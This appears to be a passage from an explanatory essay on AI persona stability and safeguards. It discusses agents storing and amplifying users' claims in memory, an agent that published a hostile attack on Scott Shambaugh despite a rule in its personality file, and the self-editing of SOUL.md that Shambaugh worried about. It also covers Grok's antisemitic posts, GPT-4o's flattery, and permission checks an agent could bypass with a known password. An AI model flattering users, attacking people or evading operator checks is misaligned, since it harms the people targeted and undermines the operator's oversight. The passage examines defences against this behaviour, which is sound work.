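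Agents such as OpenClaw write their own notes, so a filter can also act before the notes are saved. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, gave sixteen models 1,600 tasks each on OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes-Agent. A user pressed a claim in one chat, and the agent then received related questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insisted on never throwing anything away and called this Sentimental Archiving. When later asked to write a decluttering guide for a client, the agent advised cataloguing every item under Sentimental Archiving.

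Agents relied on the user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it in a note and 35.6% of runs where they had not. Some of that gap may be because agents save the claims they were already more likely to rely on. In 38.8% of runs, the note also made the claim sound more authoritative than the user had.

Four remedies were tested on one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced failures on OpenClaw only from 37.9% to 31.6%. A strong instruction not to save notes reduced failures to the level of runs that had saved nothing, but the agent then learns less about its user and misses things the user wanted it to remember.

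### Rules and permission checks

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh published the attack despite a rule in its personality file against being an asshole. A rule in a file is more text in the context. The model has to recognise that the rule applies, interpret it, and weigh it against other lines such as "Don't stand down". If the persona has already changed, the model interprets the rule through the new persona.

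A *permission check* is ordinary software between the agent and the outside world. For example, when the agent writes a post and calls its publishing tool, the software holds the call, shows the operator the draft and publishes the post only if the operator approves. The software doesn't evaluate the agent's reasons, so it holds the call however sure the agent is that it is the victim.

This works only if the agent has no other way to publish. An agent that can run commands and knows the blog's password could post directly, so the operator has to keep the password where only the checking software can use it. Similarly, an operator could make SOUL.md read-only for the agent's account, which would rule out the self-editing that Shambaugh worried about.

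Rules can help. The instruction against saving notes worked for Mao and colleagues, probably because it left little to interpret. A rule can also stop the agent from writing the attack, whereas a permission check can only block its publication. Unless the software removes the rejected draft, it stays in the context as further evidence that the agent's character is hostile. Experiments comparing rules with permission checks should therefore count hostile drafts and hostile publications separately.

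The main drawback of a check is that it requires the operator's attention. An operator as hands-off as the one in Shambaugh's case might approve a post without reading it, and even a careful operator will start to click quickly if the agent asks for approval fifty times a day. The operator can limit the check to blog posts and messages that name someone, but might then miss an insult in a routine comment.

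Checking messages one at a time also misses discrimination that is politely worded. The letting agency would have to compare decisions across many similar applicants to detect it.

A permission check is much the safer choice for a public post that nobody urgently needs, and adding a clear rule is sensible. But if someone had to approve every message in a live conversation, such as one with a tenant whose boiler has broken, that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

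### Published prompts and ended conversations

After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI deleted the code behind the old instructions. To stop Grok 4 from searching for Elon Musk's opinions and for its own surname, xAI added two new instructions, which Willison (2025) found in the company's public records. xAI told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added "even when asked" to this instruction, presumably because users had found that they could ask Grok to search.

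Publishing a prompt lets outsiders see when it was edited and test the change, though it does not steady the model itself. A prompt is also only part of the context, so the published prompts did not reveal the old instructions that xAI blamed for the worst posts. Adding an instruction can also overcorrect. If an instruction makes Grok distrust everything written about it, Grok will dismiss accurate reports of its failures along with the jokes.

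In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat app. Claude was to do this only as a last resort with persistently abusive users or when a user asked for it, and not when someone might be in danger. The user could start a new chat at once or go back and edit an earlier message. Anthropic did this out of concern for the model's possible welfare, but ending a conversation also stops abuse from accumulating in the context. Microsoft's session limit for Bing had a similar effect, but it also cut off ordinary users' long conversations.

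Ending abusive conversations is a late protection. In the experiment with increasingly abusive messages, models rarely ended the conversation before the fifth message, so most of the abuse was already in the context. It also does nothing about flattery, since a delighted user is not abusive. And people often swear at a chatbot because it has failed them. If the letting agency's agent ended the conversation whenever a tenant swore, more broken boilers would go unrepaired.

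### The case against too much stability

Users often want a model's behaviour to change. A novelist may need a convincing villain, and a student may ask for harsher criticism than the model gives by default. A programmer who has spent three hours with an agent expects it to have adapted to the project.

Ding and colleagues found evidence that this kind of adaptation is useful. They stopped a real programming session at 25 points and had three models continue it. The details of the models' next tool calls matched the recorded ones better when the context held the session's own recent text than when it held an unrelated session of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the gain came when the task stayed the same. The researchers attribute the gain to information about the task rather than the change of persona, but the same text carries both, so an operator who clears the context to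 restore the assistant's manner also loses that information.

Fiction is a harder problem for activation capping. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. Capping might make a model write dull villains, but none of their four benchmarks tested creative writing. Some role-play is still possible, since in one replay the capped Qwen accepted the role of a corrupt information broker while declining or redirecting the harmful requests. A developer could switch capping off for fiction, but the prompts it is meant to block often look like fiction.

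Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also overshoot. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Matthew Buchan in which a steering direction meant to suppress sycophancy also suppressed agreement with true statements. They did not check for this in their own steering experiment, so even the small reduction they saw could have been general disagreeableness rather than greater honesty. Filtering users' beliefs out of memory would also remove useful information. When a user's stored belief was correct, it led GPT-5.2 to correct about 40% of the science and medical questions it had previously got wrong, and those corrections would be lost.

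A steady persona can also be a bad one. If capping or reminders had held GPT-4o to its default manner in April 2025, they would have preserved the flattery. The anchor has a smaller version of this problem, since it has the model flatly deny having preferences. Lu and colleagues think a nuanced answer about a model's possible experience is better than outright denial.

These objections are strong against measures that fix a model's manner or opinions for every user, but weak against a permission check, which only delays what the agent sends to other people and leaves it free to write fiction, swear at its code or change its mind. A memory that records who said what also largely avoids them, because it gives the model more information to reason with.

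Counting how often a model changes its answer in an argument doesn't show whether it gives way when it should, because the count includes both good arguments that persuaded it and bad ones it gave in to. An evaluator could give the model good and bad arguments against its answers and compare how often it changes its answer after each kind. Suppose one model changes its answer after 5% of the good arguments and 3% of the bad ones. A second changes its answer after 90% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones, and a third after 80% and 10%. The first model is the steadiest, but only the third responds very differently to good and bad arguments.
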